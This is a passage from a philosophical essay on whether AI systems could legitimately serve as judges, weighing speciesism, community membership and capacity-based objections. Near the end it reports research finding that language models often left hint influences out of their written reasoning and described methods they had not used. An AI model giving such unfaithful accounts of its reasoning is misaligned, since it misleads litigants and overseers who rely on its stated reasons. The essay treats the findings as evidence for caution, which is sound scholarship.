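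Estrada (2020), in *Human supremacy as posthuman risk*, takes the term "human supremacy" from writers on animals and the environment and applies it to AI. He uses it for the view that public policy should systematically put human interests above all others. He deliberately echoes the phrase "white supremacy", although he acknowledges that comparing oppressed people with livestock is insensitive to the history of slavery, which relied on that comparison. He mainly criticizes the AI researcher Joanna Bryson, who wrote "Robots should be slaves". He doesn't discuss courts, but he warns of the danger of "the classification of agents by type", and a rule that only human beings may judge would classify agents in that way.

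People now use the word "speciesist" in arguments about machines as well as animals. Elon Musk told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he had once asked Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, how Page would make sure humanity was all right if AI got out of control. Musk said Page called him a speciesist. A columnist then adopted the label in Spiked's *Like Elon Musk, I’m a speciesist and proud of it* (2023).

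De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Anti-Robot Speciesism* that prejudice against robots can be speciesism even though robots aren't a species. They use the term because people treat a robot differently for not belonging to *Homo sapiens*, even if it has the same skills and looks the same as a person.

These terms cover quite different complaints, though. Estrada and Page object to putting human interests first, but someone who wants human judges may only be saying who should do a certain job, without putting anybody's interests first.

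### Does refusing an office wrong anyone?

When people shut a pig in a crate to get cheap bacon, they discount its interest in moving about. This is the usual complaint about speciesism, and Singer's principle of equal consideration applies directly to such cases. It is much less clear how the complaint applies to a machine that isn't made a judge.

Speciesism can involve worse treatment as well as worse consideration, and turning down a candidate could count as treatment. But if a program has no interests, being turned down doesn't make it worse off, so nobody has wronged it, even if their reasons were silly.

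Relying on this reply alone would be rash, because machines might come to have interests. Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, notes that scientists increasingly take seriously the possibility that AI systems will soon be sentient. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that the debate about sentience has obscured a more direct route to moral status for AI, one that doesn't depend on whether the systems can feel.

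Even if a machine matters morally as much as anyone does, it has no general right to judge other people. A ten-year-old has full moral status, and we don't wrong her by not letting her be a judge. Ohio doesn't wrong a brilliant Norwegian by not giving him a seat on its Supreme Court. Moral status protects someone from being harmed or ignored, but it doesn't entitle them to the power over others that a judge has. Courts exist for the people who come before them, so even a strong wish to be a judge is little reason to appoint someone.

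The critic can fairly reply that although nobody has a right to be a judge, Britain wronged women by barring all of them from the bench until Parliament changed the law in 1919. Even a woman who would never have got the job was wronged, because she was denied her claim to be considered on grounds relevant to judging. Volokh briefly imagines AI judges so sophisticated that we begin to think of them as having rights, including "the right to compete for interesting jobs", though he regards this as even more hypothetical than the rest of his argument. If such machines existed, a law that excluded them for an irrelevant reason could wrong them in the same way.

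This comparison can't show that being human is irrelevant to judging. The bar on women was wrong because sex is irrelevant to whether someone can or should judge, but the ten-year-old's age is relevant. The two sides disagree about whether being human is more like sex or more like age in this respect.

### The farmers' scales

A preference can be bad even if it doesn't wrong whoever is turned down. Suppose a village weighs its grain on old scales that stick, and refuses to use better ones because a rival village made them. The refusal doesn't wrong the better scales, but it harms the farmers who are paid for less grain than they brought.

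In *Robophobia*, the law professor Andrew Keane Woods objects to bias against robots because it is "bad for us", and leaves open whether robots deserve fair treatment. He asks us to imagine that the best available doctor disgusts us, perhaps because of the doctor's race or something as trivial as a choice of jewellery. The disgust makes it harder to get good treatment, and Woods thinks that disgust at robots can have the same effect.

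Woods anticipates the reply that people may choose whatever doctor or judge they like. He describes a man called Alfred, who likes the warm touch of human doctors and accepts that they succeed less often. If Alfred chooses only for himself, he bears most of the harm. But his preference also harms other people when he takes his child to a human doctor, drives himself around town although he overrates his driving, and ignores the algorithm his bank offers him for managing its loans.

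A court case always involves other people, so if Tom insists on a human judge, Chris gets one too. If a country requires human judges, every litigant gets one, including those who would prefer a machine.

How much this matters depends on how good the machine is. If it is only as good as the human judge, choosing the human doesn't make a mistaken ruling any more likely, though it may make the case slower and more expensive, so it's hard to object strongly to the preference. But many people say they would insist on a human judge even if the machine were better, and then some litigants would get a wrong decision where the machine would have given a correct one. So the charge of humanity-fetishism gets more serious as machines improve, whether or not they ever acquire interests.

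Woods rejects any *right* to have a human do the job, but he doesn't think we should always prefer robots. He accepts that a more accurate system may shift its errors onto people who are already badly off, or give the company that owns it too much power. He also recognises that we can't call a decision-maker better until we know what we want from it. Self-driving cars that were safer than human drivers but only went five miles an hour would be useless. Someone who thinks litigants are entitled to a human judge will say that a court without one is like such a car, safe but no good for its purpose. Counting errors can't show that they're wrong, although it does show what they are asking other litigants to give up.

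### Four candidates for one seat

To find out whether an objection to machine judges is about species, we need to vary the judge's species separately from its other traits. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) similarly varied a creature's species separately from its mental abilities to study how language models value animals.

Suppose that a trial court in Ohio has a vacancy and four candidates apply.

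- The Ohioan is human and has lived in the state all her life.
- The Norwegian is human too, but she has never set foot in Ohio and has no ties to anyone there.
- The Martian landed last month. It isn't human and doesn't belong to any community on earth, but it can do everything that a good human judge can.
- The robot came from a factory as a kind of infant, and a family in Toledo raised it. It went to the local school, and it has friends, neighbours and a car loan.

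All four know Ohio law, understand the reasons they give and feel for the people in front of them. They would all pass Volokh's blind test. The robot's upbringing is meant to answer an objection by Kerr and Mathen, who doubt that an AI could really follow rules because it would lack "a childhood, adolescence, and early adulthood" among the people whose rules those are.

The three conditions give different verdicts on these candidates:

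| Candidate | Species condition | Capacity condition | Membership condition (people of Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohioan | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Norwegian | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Martian | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Robot raised in Toledo | Reject | Accept | Accept |

The Ohioan and the robot differ only in species, since both are members and have the same abilities. The Ohioan and the Norwegian differ only in membership, as do the robot and the Martian. If any candidate no longer understood what they write, that candidate would fail the capacity condition, but the verdicts under the other two conditions wouldn't change.

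Turning down the Martian doesn't by itself show that someone is speciesist, because the Martian is an outsider as well as a non-human. If they would also turn down the Norwegian, they probably care about membership. If they would accept her, species is a plausible explanation, but so is the fact that Norway and Ohio trade with each other and live under many of the same treaties, while nobody has a treaty with Mars. The robot is therefore a better test than the Martian, because it shares as much with the people of Ohio as the Ohioan does.

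An objection to machine judges is speciesist only if it rejects the Martian or the robot for its species alone. Even then, someone might try to justify the rejection, most plausibly by appealing to the loyalty to humanity that Williams defended. But that loyalty is most defensible when it rests on shared life rather than biology, and the robot has shared its whole life with human beings.

### A membership rule can hide a species rule

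The robot can meet the membership condition only if a robot can belong to the people of Ohio. Suppose the state refuses ever to make the robot a citizen because it isn't human, and then announces that only citizens may be judges. The robot officially fails a membership condition, but the state has already applied a species condition in deciding who can be a citizen.

People have used formal eligibility rules to exclude each other from the legal profession. In 1890 the California Supreme Court refused to admit Hong Yen Chang, a graduate of Columbia Law School, to practise law. It held that he wasn't a citizen and couldn't become one, because federal law barred Chinese immigrants from naturalising, so it didn't have to say that Chinese people couldn't be lawyers. The same court admitted him posthumously in 2015.

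So when an objector says that a judge must be "one of us", we have to ask who may *become* one of us, and on what terms. It would be a real membership rule to say that anyone who settles in Ohio and takes on the duties of living there may eventually serve as a judge. Both the Norwegian and the Martian could satisfy that rule after some years.

The same problem arises if the relevant community is humankind rather than Ohio. That would include the Norwegian, which many people will prefer, and exclude the Martian for now. The robot's case is harder because it depends on what "humankind" means. If it means those who live a human life together, the robot has a strong claim to belong. If it means everyone with human DNA, the objector is again making species a condition.

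### Trying it on real objections

In a discussion among British judges about AI, one participant wanted a decision, "as a matter of principle, made by a human being", in cases involving matters such as prison or child custody. Village, an Irish magazine that reported the remark, interprets it as a point about legitimacy, not sentiment. That may be right, but the remark fits all three conditions, so we would have to ask the judge about the robot from Toledo to find out.

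Some objectors have said enough for us to guess their answers. Kerr and Mathen believe that justifying a decision is a moral exercise that only a member of the community can perform. Taken literally, this objection excludes the Norwegian and the Martian but admits the robot, provided that its childhood was real. The objection isn't speciesist. It would become so only if Kerr and Mathen accepted that the robot met all their requirements and rejected it anyway.

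Afrouzi also rejects a Martian judge, but a different kind. This Martian knows the position and motion of every particle in the universe, and it decides a case by calculating what ink a human judge would have put on the page. Afrouzi rejects a "syntax monster" too, which makes the same prediction from patterns in legal texts. Both always predict correctly. Afrouzi objects that neither can give Tom a reason to pay Chris, since neither bases its decision on one. A human who reached verdicts by such calculations would fail for the same reason, and a Martian who weighed arguments as we do would pass. This condition concerns a judge's capacities, so Afrouzi can reject every AI that works like the monster without being a speciesist.

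An objection about accountability can also pass the test. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) bases a human judge's legitimacy on a system for holding the judge responsible, and raises the question of how to reproduce that system for AI agents acting on their own. The objection would no longer apply to the robot from Toledo if the robot had something to lose and Ohio could discipline it and remove it from office. The paper also suggests that AI arbitrators may be useful in business disputes where the parties can't find a human they both regard as impartial. Not belonging is an advantage there, so the Martian might be the best of the four candidates.

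Even Volokh, who would normally accept all four, allows that we might want to leave some questions about our deepest values, such as abortion, only to "our fellow human beings". An all-human council could review those decisions, and Chief Justice Robots would keep about 90% of the job. This exception is hard to classify because Volokh suggests choosing the council's members for qualities like wisdom and statesmanship, which the Martian and the robot could have. A council chosen for those qualities needn't be all human, and Volokh doesn't say what else we might want from its members.

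### When people deny the robot's abilities

The test assumes that people accept the description of the candidates, and they may not. De Freitas and colleagues interviewed people about imaginary robots that were indistinguishable from humans in every way. Most still preferred humans, and many eventually gave biology as the reason. They also believed the robots would lack consciousness, a soul or empathy. An objection that seems to be about capacity may therefore be about species, if the objector has concluded that the robot can't feel *because* it isn't human.

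Some of these people may have had reasonable doubts. A machine could behave as if it felt pity without feeling any, and biology might be good evidence about which things can feel. Such doubts are a less likely explanation for one of the experiments. When the researchers described the robots as working in hazardous places, people became less willing to believe that the robots could comprehend being harmed. A dangerous job doesn't change what a robot can comprehend, but it gives people a motive not to think about that. The experiments mainly used commercial settings, so we can't tell from them how people would reason about a judge.

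We can also ask anyone who turns down the robot from Toledo because it "doesn't really understand" what the robot could do, or what scientists could discover about it, that would change their mind. If they can answer, their objection is about ability, and we can look at the evidence for it. Someone who would reject the robot whatever the evidence showed is probably applying the species condition.

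## Are the objections really about what machines cannot do?

Most people who object to machine judges think judging takes some ability that machines lack, and they don't mention species. Lawyers and philosophers have proposed several such abilities. If judging does require one that JR-R lacks, a senator can vote against JR-R without being prejudiced, because he would also vote against a human candidate who lacked it.

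### A point of view of one's own

In *Artificial Wisdom?* (2019), Joshua Davis, a law professor in San Francisco, predicts that AI will overtake people at describing the law, forecasting what courts will do and writing persuasive arguments. He thinks part of judging may still be beyond it, for these reasons:

1. Judges have to make moral judgments.
2. Moral judgment takes a first-person point of view, so there has to be someone for whom things matter.
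3. Computers can't have a first-person point of view.

Davis offers these as likely rather than proven, and doesn't claim to have made the full case for any of them.

The first premise is the most secure. Legal philosophers have argued for decades over whether a judge needs moral judgment to find out what the law is. Ronald Dworkin thought so, because he held that judges should look for the reading of the law that fits past decisions and makes the best moral sense of them. Legal positivists hold that the law depends on social facts, such as what a parliament enacted, and some deny that it also depends on morality. But Davis points out that even these positivists expect judges to use moral judgment when they *apply* the law. If a statute forbids "unconscionable" terms, a judge has to decide whether it is unconscionable to charge a frightened pensioner 400% interest.

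Much of a court's work, such as finding that a customer hasn't paid an invoice, requires no moral insight. So even if Davis's whole argument succeeds, it reserves only some cases for people, which is all Davis claims.

To support the second premise, he describes two ways of giving a program moral standards. People can supply general principles, or supply many examples of good and bad decisions and let the program find the pattern. Either way, he argues, the program relies on people's perceptions of right and wrong, so it inherits their mistakes and needs new instructions when circumstances change.

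Children also learn morality from principles and examples, and they inherit plenty of mistakes, but supposedly they differ from models because they can grow up to criticise what their parents taught them. Language models can criticise views that are common in their training text, such as old defences of slavery, but Davis could answer that they are only repeating later critics. It isn't obvious how anyone would tell whether a model or a law student was reasoning independently or repeating other people's criticism.

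The third premise is the weakest. Davis argues that science has no satisfactory account of consciousness, free will or the unified self, and that computers seem to be entirely products of science. But brains are physical objects too, and people have points of view even though science lacks such an account.

Davis also discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with an English rulebook that tells him which Chinese symbols to send out in response to those that come in. His replies fool native speakers, yet he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding. Davis notes that Searle left open the possibility that computers might one day be conscious, and denied only that a good imitation of consciousness guarantees it. The thought experiment gives a reason not to infer understanding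 from a well-written opinion, but it can't show that the opinion's author understood nothing.

Avery (2026), in *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, restates Davis's case and considers a reply from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who suggested that human consciousness may be a kind of illusion. Avery answers that people at least live inside the illusion. They treat reasons as their own and accept blame, whereas AI systems don't, in his experience, "profess" to do so. This distinction is fragile, because a company could quickly train a chatbot to say it accepts blame, and that would prove little. Avery also allows that machines may already have a point of view without our knowing it.

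### Caring whether it's true

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing, instead distinguished "reckoning" from judgment in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Reckoning was his word for the calculation computers do, and he thought they were extraordinarily good at it. Judgment, as he used the word, also requires a commitment to getting the world right and a willingness to take responsibility for the result.

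Smith argues that a judge must have judgment, and that AI systems only reckon. Suppose an accountant's books balance perfectly although the warehouse is empty. If he only reckons, he is satisfied, because the numbers all agree. An accountant with judgment knows that the numbers are supposed to describe real stock, so he goes to look in the warehouse.

Some of their mistakes fit this description. In 2026, contributors to Lawfare who had briefed federal judges on AI described models that produce high-quality legal work alongside "confident and consequential errors". A model can cite a precedent that is consistent with everything else on the page but doesn't exist.

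But a model with a search tool can look the precedent up, which is the equivalent of a trip to the warehouse. Smith could reply that a machine that checks because its developers trained it to still doesn't *care* whether the case is real. That may be true, but it is also true of a bored judge who checks citations only because the court's checklist requires it. And once the machine checks as reliably as a conscientious person would, we can no longer infer from its errors that it doesn't care and would need other evidence.

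Smith was writing about the systems of the 2010s, and his account of what they couldn't do is now partly out of date. But his distinction doesn't depend on those systems or on biology. A machine that cared whether it got the world right would have what he thought judgment required.

### Seeing the person in the dock

In *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, the philosopher Janna van Grunsven (2026) starts from moral perception, her term for something people do all day without noticing. A father, for example, feels his daughter shiver and wraps her up because he perceives her discomfort directly. We do this less well with some people than with others. Non-autistic people have long treated autistic people's gestures as meaningless, though the parent of an autistic child can gradually learn to see what the child's gestures express.

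Van Grunsven argues that modern law, at its best, aims to help us see each other better. For example, the Americans with Disabilities Act makes employers accommodate disabled workers, so their colleagues meet them and get used to treating them as equals. The courtroom also helps, because a judge has to face a particular defendant with a complicated life. AI systems work from what they can quantify, and she fears they will miss everything else about the defendant.

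She admits that human judges often see badly too. By her figures, employers won 92% of the cases in the decade after the Act took effect. A machine could therefore be blind in some ways and still do better, though this doesn't refute her, since she describes what law aspires to rather than what it usually achieves. And appeal judges decide most of their cases from written records and may never meet the defendant.

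Van Grunsven also worries that a machine would project past rulings into the future, whereas human judges mature, retire and make way for people with newer values. A court could replace its software far more often than the Senate replaces a judge, so the software's values needn't be outdated. The harder problem, which she takes from the law professors Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman, is who would choose the values for the next version.

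All this rests on enactivism, the theory that only living beings can make sense of the world, because only they must keep themselves going and so have something at stake. If it is correct, the robot from Toledo has never perceived anyone, however kind it seems. This comes closer than the other arguments to objecting to what a judge *is*, but it doesn't require a judge to belong to a particular species, since a living Martian could qualify. Other theories of the mind don't require life for thinking, so an enactivist who wants to exclude the robot has to show that those theories are wrong.

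### Hard cases

Lucy confines his argument to hard cases in the appeal courts of common-law countries such as England and the United States. In a hard case the existing rules don't settle the answer, so the judges must choose between readings that good lawyers could defend, and they must give their reasons in public. Lucy criticises "technological evangelists" for their claims about law's certainty and determinacy and about the partiality of human judges. He thinks these claims are incompatible with how such courts work, and that acting on them would replace adjudication instead of improving it.

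This is a good reply to someone who thinks judging is just slow calculation, but it is a weaker objection to language models, which don't need the law to be certain. In Posner and Saran's experiment on the car accident, GPT-5 handled South Dakota's vague standard as well as it handled Wyoming's firm rule. Models can also write out reasons at whatever length a court might want.

Perhaps machines lack a sense of when to bend a rule. The human judges in Posner and Saran's war crimes experiment bent one for the sympathetic defendant. A Washington Post piece, excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, said this shows either "the manifest fallibility of human judges or their superior wisdom". To find out which, we would need to know whether the judges had a good reason or just liked the man better, and we can't learn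 that from their votes or from any test that only compares verdicts.

### Two robots and a coin

Volokh would say that we don't need to know. When he set out his view in 2019, he accepted that there might never be a program that could write a persuasive legal argument of any complexity. Many programs can now do so, which makes his argument more urgent.

Volokh imagines two machine judges. One, Hal, applies rules of law programmed into it. The other, Robby, generates millions of possible opinions and screens each against the binding precedents. If expert readers found Robby's opinions more faithful to the rules than Hal's, Volokh would appoint Robby, on the principle that "rule-following is as rule-following does". He treats wisdom and compassion the same way. If the readers find the machine's judgments the most compassionate, litigants have, in his view, what they need, whether or not the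 machine itself is compassionate.

He also writes that a machine judge should give reasons that *support* its decision, but they needn't be its actual reasons for reaching it. Those may be mathematical transformations that mean nothing to anyone. He thinks people aren't so different, since we often have a reaction first and then look for an explanation that will persuade others.

In 1982 a judge in Manhattan, Alan Friess, let a coin toss decide whether a pickpocket would serve 20 days in jail or 30. Both sentences were lawful, and any competent lawyer could have written a respectable defence of either. New York barred Friess from judicial office.

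Volokh could point out that coins are inconsistent, and that a series of test cases would expose a judge who relied on one. That is a good reason to get rid of such judges. But suppose Friess's coin always landed on a defensible sentence, and a clerk then wrote an excellent justification for it. The pickpocket would still have a complaint, because he asked why he was going to jail for 30 days and the true reason would be that the coin came up heads.

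### The Martian and the syntax monster

Afrouzi has built an argument on this kind of complaint. He borrows from Dennett, who imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict, days in advance, the ink marks that would record Wall Street's closing prices. The Martians would see only a cloud of particles and would not know what a share was. Afrouzi imagines such a Martian as a judge, predicting the ink marks that a human judge would have made in Tom's case.

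The syntax monster makes the same prediction from text, giving extra weight to that judge's past writing. Afrouzi stipulates that both creatures match the judge's opinion word for word.

Their opinions are therefore as well reasoned as any human judge's. But when an opinion says that Tom must pay because he promised to, the promise isn't why the Martian ruled against him. The Martian printed the word "promised", like the rest of the opinion, because a human judge would have written it.

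For many jobs this wouldn't matter. If an economist fell ill, the monster could supply her market forecast, because forecasts rest on correlations anyway. If a newspaper's literary critic missed her deadline, her editor could print the monster's prediction of her review. Afrouzi thinks judges are different, and his argument can be set out like this:

1. In any legal system worth having, a judge's decision must rest on reasons of a kind that could justify it.
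2. AI systems, present and future, decide by finding correlations.
3. A correlation is not a reason of that kind.
4. So the decisions of AI systems lack something that a legal system worth having requires.

The argument avoids the problems Davis ran into. Afrouzi doesn't assume that machines are unconscious, and he is willing to suppose that the monster understands every word it writes. He also doesn't object that its workings are hidden, because he thinks that if we could see exactly how it decided, we would see that it decided in the wrong way.

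He also demands very little from human judges. It is enough for him that a judge says "There is a rule against this and you broke it", even if the judge applied the rule mechanically and the rule is a bad one. A tyrant's whim would also meet his standard, because it is at least an attempt to say why Tom should pay.

This low standard creates a problem that Afrouzi doesn't fully address. Volokh's Hal applies rules mechanically, so it seems to have a rationale. Afrouzi limits his argument to systems that learn from data, which excludes Hal. But programmers have written programs like Hal for decades, so the argument can't be about machines in general. It would allow a crude program that looks up the speeding fine in a table but exclude a far more capable one that learned the law by reading.

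### Does it matter what the decision rested on?

Volokh holds that good supporting reasons are enough, and Afrouzi has two replies. The first, which applies to the magic coin, is that we require the judge's *decision* to rest on something that might justify it. It isn't enough that a justification exists, because an onlooker could supply one for almost any ruling.

Afrouzi's second reply is that in many cases no answer is right in advance, because the law would support several. The court's answer is right partly because it came out of a process we could defend before we knew the result. We can defend a process in which someone weighs the reasons on each side. He doesn't think we could defend one that consults the position of the planets, even if a talented writer always produced a good opinion afterwards.

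It wouldn't help to have a human judge check that each of the machine's decisions was justified. She would have to consider every case afresh, and the machine would be redundant because she would be doing the judging herself. Afrouzi adds that busy judges might be tempted to approve whatever the machine had written.

Volokh has a better answer than Afrouzi acknowledges. Volokh's proposed machine would write the best argument it could for each possible result, compare the arguments, and choose the result with the most persuasive one. In that design the argument comes before the decision and determines it. If Tom's promise makes the case for Chris stronger, then the promise is part of why Chris wins. This is much closer to what judges are supposed to do than to consulting the planets. Whether a real system works this way depends on the system.

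Afrouzi doesn't want to abolish traffic lights, so he explains that a traffic light makes no demands of its own, and that it is the law that demands that drivers stop when the light is red. But a legislature could also pass a law that people must pay whatever a certain program calculates that they owe. The program would then be part of what the law demands, as the traffic light is, and the legislature would have its reasons for relying on it. Afrouzi needs to explain why that law would be worse, and the obvious explanation is that Tom is entitled to an answer about his own case. That is a claim about what courts owe people, and no fact about a machine's abilities can establish it.

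### Hidden motives and silent juries

Human judges don't always know why they decide as they do. In *Scaling Laws* (2026), Frazier and Cox discuss Cox's argument that machines may struggle to explain their decisions, but people often do too, especially when a judge is unsure what she ought to do. If a judge rules for the landlord because he reminds her of her uncle, then writes three pages about the lease, she seems no better at explaining her decision than a machine that struggles to explain its own.

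Afrouzi replies that this proves too much. If human judges have no real rationales, he says, we should worry about human courts, but that doesn't give us a reason to appoint machines. This slightly misses the point, because his opponent only has to show that people share the defect, not that machines are good judges. If people do share it, it can't be the reason for preferring them to machines.

His other replies are stronger. Some people say that a judge's reasoning is only brain cells firing, just as a machine's is only statistics. Afrouzi answers that this compares different levels. Firing brain cells correspond to the electricity in a computer's circuits, and the human counterpart of the machine's statistics is reasoning. He also denies that doubts about particular judges justify giving up on reasons altogether, since people can usually tell a much better decision from a much worse one.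 And he argues that we can only suspect that a human judge's stated reasons are not the real ones, whereas we know this about a machine's.

Afrouzi is less sure what to do about juries. A jury in a criminal trial announces "guilty" or "not guilty" without giving reasons. Its discussions are secret, and the jurors may have voted for twelve different reasons. He calls this objection "powerful" and sketches three answers without committing to any.

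Juries settle facts, but they also decide whether a driver took *reasonable* care, which is a standard like "unconscionable". So he would be wrong to say that juries only settle facts, for which causes and correlations are good enough. Saying so would let AI systems serve on juries, which he thinks may not be a terrible outcome.

A more promising answer is that each juror has reasons for her vote, even if the verdict as a whole has none. Appeal courts have a milder version of the same problem when five judges agree on the result but disagree about why. On this answer, juries can meet Afrouzi's requirement, which concerns what a decision rests on, not what anyone publishes. The answer doesn't help anyone who thinks reasons must be public, as Lucy does for hard cases.

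The remaining answer is that jurors, unlike a machine, had their own reasons for the verdict, even if they kept them secret. The explanation a judge may later construct for that verdict therefore differs from a machine's after-the-fact justification, though the two might look the same. This answer works only if machines have no reasons of their own, which his critics dispute.

If all three answers fail, Afrouzi would limit his argument to trials without juries. It would then not cover many of the most serious criminal cases, where people probably most want a human to decide.

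### Do today's models only correlate?

The argument now depends on the second premise, that AI systems decide only by correlation. Afrouzi writes that people are speaking metaphorically when they say an AI decides a case, and that it actually predicts which outcome humans will regard as correct. He thinks more data and computing power could make these predictions more accurate but could never make them anything other than predictions.

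Something close to a small syntax monster exists. Lucy describes a study by Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues, who took the 2,000 most common words and short phrases from judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and used them to predict how the court had ruled. Their predictions were right 79% of the time on average. Afrouzi's description fits their program, which made these predictions without any understanding of why either side should win.

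The objection that a machine merely predicts what judges do fits GPT-5 less well. Such a machine would have made the judges' mistakes about the car accident, and GPT-5 made none. Afrouzi can answer that GPT-5 was predicting what *professors* regard as correct, and that may be true. But a student who reaches the answer her professors regard as correct by applying the rule they taught her isn't merely predicting what they think.

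Developers have also changed how they train models. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, which is roughly what the syntax monster does. To produce the reasoning model R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek (2025) then had such a model attempt mathematics and programming problems and rewarded it for correct final answers, however it reached them. That stage doesn't teach the model to imitate anyone. Afrouzi could call it a search for steps that correlate with reward, but law students also learn from being told whether they got the answer right.

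Test results alone can't settle this, because the syntax monster is stipulated to get the same results, so we have to look inside the machine. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews studies in which researchers could detect some moral concepts in a model's internal activity. This doesn't show that the model uses them. A doctor might be able to tell from a judge's pulse that she dislikes a witness, even if her pulse has no effect on her ruling.

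Better evidence comes from experiments that change a model's internal representations. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic describe one in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. It answered "Austin", and they found that it had represented "Texas" internally. When they replaced that representation with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So its answer depended on an intermediate step, not just on matching "Dallas" and "capital" with "Austin".

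If "Tom promised" could play the same part in a ruling that "Texas" played in this answer, the ruling would rest partly on the promise. That seems to be all Afrouzi's undemanding standard requires. The experiment shows that a system can learn from correlations in text and still do something other than report them. It doesn't show that models decide contract disputes in the right way, since those are much more complicated than a question about Texas.

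The same research also gives Afrouzi some support. When Lindsey and colleagues had the model add 36 and 59, it combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When they asked how it had done the sum, its answer described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. That method is valid, but the model hadn't used it.

Other researchers at Anthropic measured how often this happens in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions, sometimes with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model had mentioned the hint in its written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. These models are old now, and the figures may not hold for newer ones. Still, a litigant who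 learned that her judge usually concealed such influences would want a new trial.

Afrouzi is right that a good written opinion doesn't prove a good rationale, but wrong that we know in advance that a machine can't have one. A machine's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but the same is true of a person, and the machine is easier to investigate. Volokh points out that nobody can reliably test a human judge by giving her the same case twice, once with a white defendant and once with a black one. We can test a program this way because we can run it the second time with no memory of the first.

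### Who else would fail?

None of these arguments is speciesist. Each is based on something a judge should be able to do, and on why it matters to the people in court. The same conditions can also rule out human beings. Friess, a human judge, failed Afrouzi's condition when he used a coin. Afrouzi also mentions courts where judges copy payment orders straight from software into their judgments, and he accepts that his argument counts against these orders too, although a person signs them. A clever lawyer with no moral sense would fail Davis's condition, and one who didn't care whether the witnesses were lying would fail Smith's.

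Volokh quotes a 1968 Soviet song by Yuliy Kim, written in honour of two lawyers who had defended critics of the invasion of Czechoslovakia. The singer looks at the judges, with their grey hair and their families, and sees "the same kind of people as me". He can't understand how they fail to understand. The judges had every human ability people want in a judge, including mercy, but this didn't help the defendants. This is a problem for anyone who defends human judges by listing what humans can do, because a defendant needs a judge who uses those abilities.

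The arguments may also be temporary. If a machine came to have a point of view, care about the truth, or decide for reasons, the corresponding objection would no longer apply. Afrouzi resists this, saying that an artificial judge with real rationales would be "purely fictional" and that people would surely call it something other than AI. They might, but a court considering appointing it would still want to know whether it could judge.

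When machines acquire an ability that objectors said a judge needs, objectors can always propose another. Davis quotes Searle's remark that defenders of AI feel, with some justice, that "the goal posts are being constantly moved". Adding a requirement can be honest, since we sometimes learn what we valued in a judge only when we meet something that has everything else. But objectors need to justify each new requirement separately and apply it to human candidates as well.

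We can fairly ask for more evidence from machines than from people, because a machine that says it is moved may have learned the phrase from people who were. That justifies caution about appointing machines as judges while we are unsure what they can do, but not a permanent rule against them. Anyone who wants a permanent rule needs an objection that would still hold if machines turned out to have the relevant abilities.

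## Must a judge belong to the community it judges?

Kerr and Mathen argue that judges have to justify their decisions, that justification is an "inherently moral exercise", and that only a member of a community can justify decisions about its disputes. If so, JR-R could write flawless opinions and still not be fit to judge, much as a visitor to France can know more about French politics than most French people and still have no vote there.

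Kerr and Mathen made two other objections that are easy to confuse with this one. One concerns the oath to support the US Constitution, which the Constitution requires federal judges to swear or affirm. JR-R said the words, but Kerr and Mathen thought a robot programmed to believe it is human can't have the moral intention that makes them a promise. They considered the oath the most promising *constitutional* ground for challenging an AI judge. The objection would no longer apply if Americans amended the Constitution to drop the oath, and it might not apply to a robot that knew it was a robot.

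The other objection is about following rules. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out that someone watching a road could learn to predict that cars will stop at red lights without seeing why they should. Drivers who accept the rule treat the red light as a *reason* to stop and criticise people who don't stop. Kerr and Mathen doubt that an AI could take the drivers' point of view.

Of the three arguments, only the one about membership counts against a Norwegian who applies for a seat on an Ohio court. She isn't from Ohio, but she could mean her oath and treat Ohio's statutes as reasons.

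When Kerr and Mathen presented their paper, Jack Balkin's reply was partly a joke. In *John Roberts*, he writes that he "demurred, arguing for a canon of avoidance", as the real Chief Justice might have done. Under this canon, American courts try not to settle a constitutional question if they can decide the case without doing so. Applied to robots, it would mean leaving the question alone until a real case requires an answer. That is often sensible, but it would have worked badly with JR-R, which had been deciding cases for years before anyone had a reason to ask.

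### A guest at dinner

Kerr and Mathen's argument about membership runs roughly like this:

1. Judging a case includes justifying the decision as well as reaching it.
2. Justifying a decision is a moral act, in which the judge speaks for a community and tells the people involved why its standards require this result.
3. Only a member of the community can speak for it in this way.
4. A machine isn't a member.
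5. So a machine can't do everything that judging includes.

Volokh could accept the first premise, since he wants machine judges to write opinions. He would reject the second, because he thinks an opinion succeeds if it persuades its readers, whoever or whatever wrote it.

The third premise is the unusual one. To see its appeal, suppose a family has a guest to dinner, and the teenage son is rude to his grandmother. The guest tells him to apologise and correctly explains why he should. The boy may answer that it's none of the guest's business, but he couldn't give that answer to his mother if she had said the same thing. Her reasons would be no better than the guest's, but she has a standing in the family that the guest lacks.

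But suppose the grandmother is tired of arguing and the whole family asks the guest to decide who was in the wrong. The guest still isn't a member of the family, but the boy can no longer say that it's none of the guest's business. So it isn't obvious that someone has to belong to a group to speak for it. Lawyers often write "we deny these claims" on behalf of a company that has never employed them.

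### "Our" principles

Ronald Dworkin's work offers the third premise some support. In *Law's Empire* (1986), he distinguished several kinds of political community. In a rulebook community, people treat the law as a compromise, follow its rules, and think they owe each other nothing more. In a community of principle, people also accept that the principles behind the rules bind them, even in cases nobody has considered yet.

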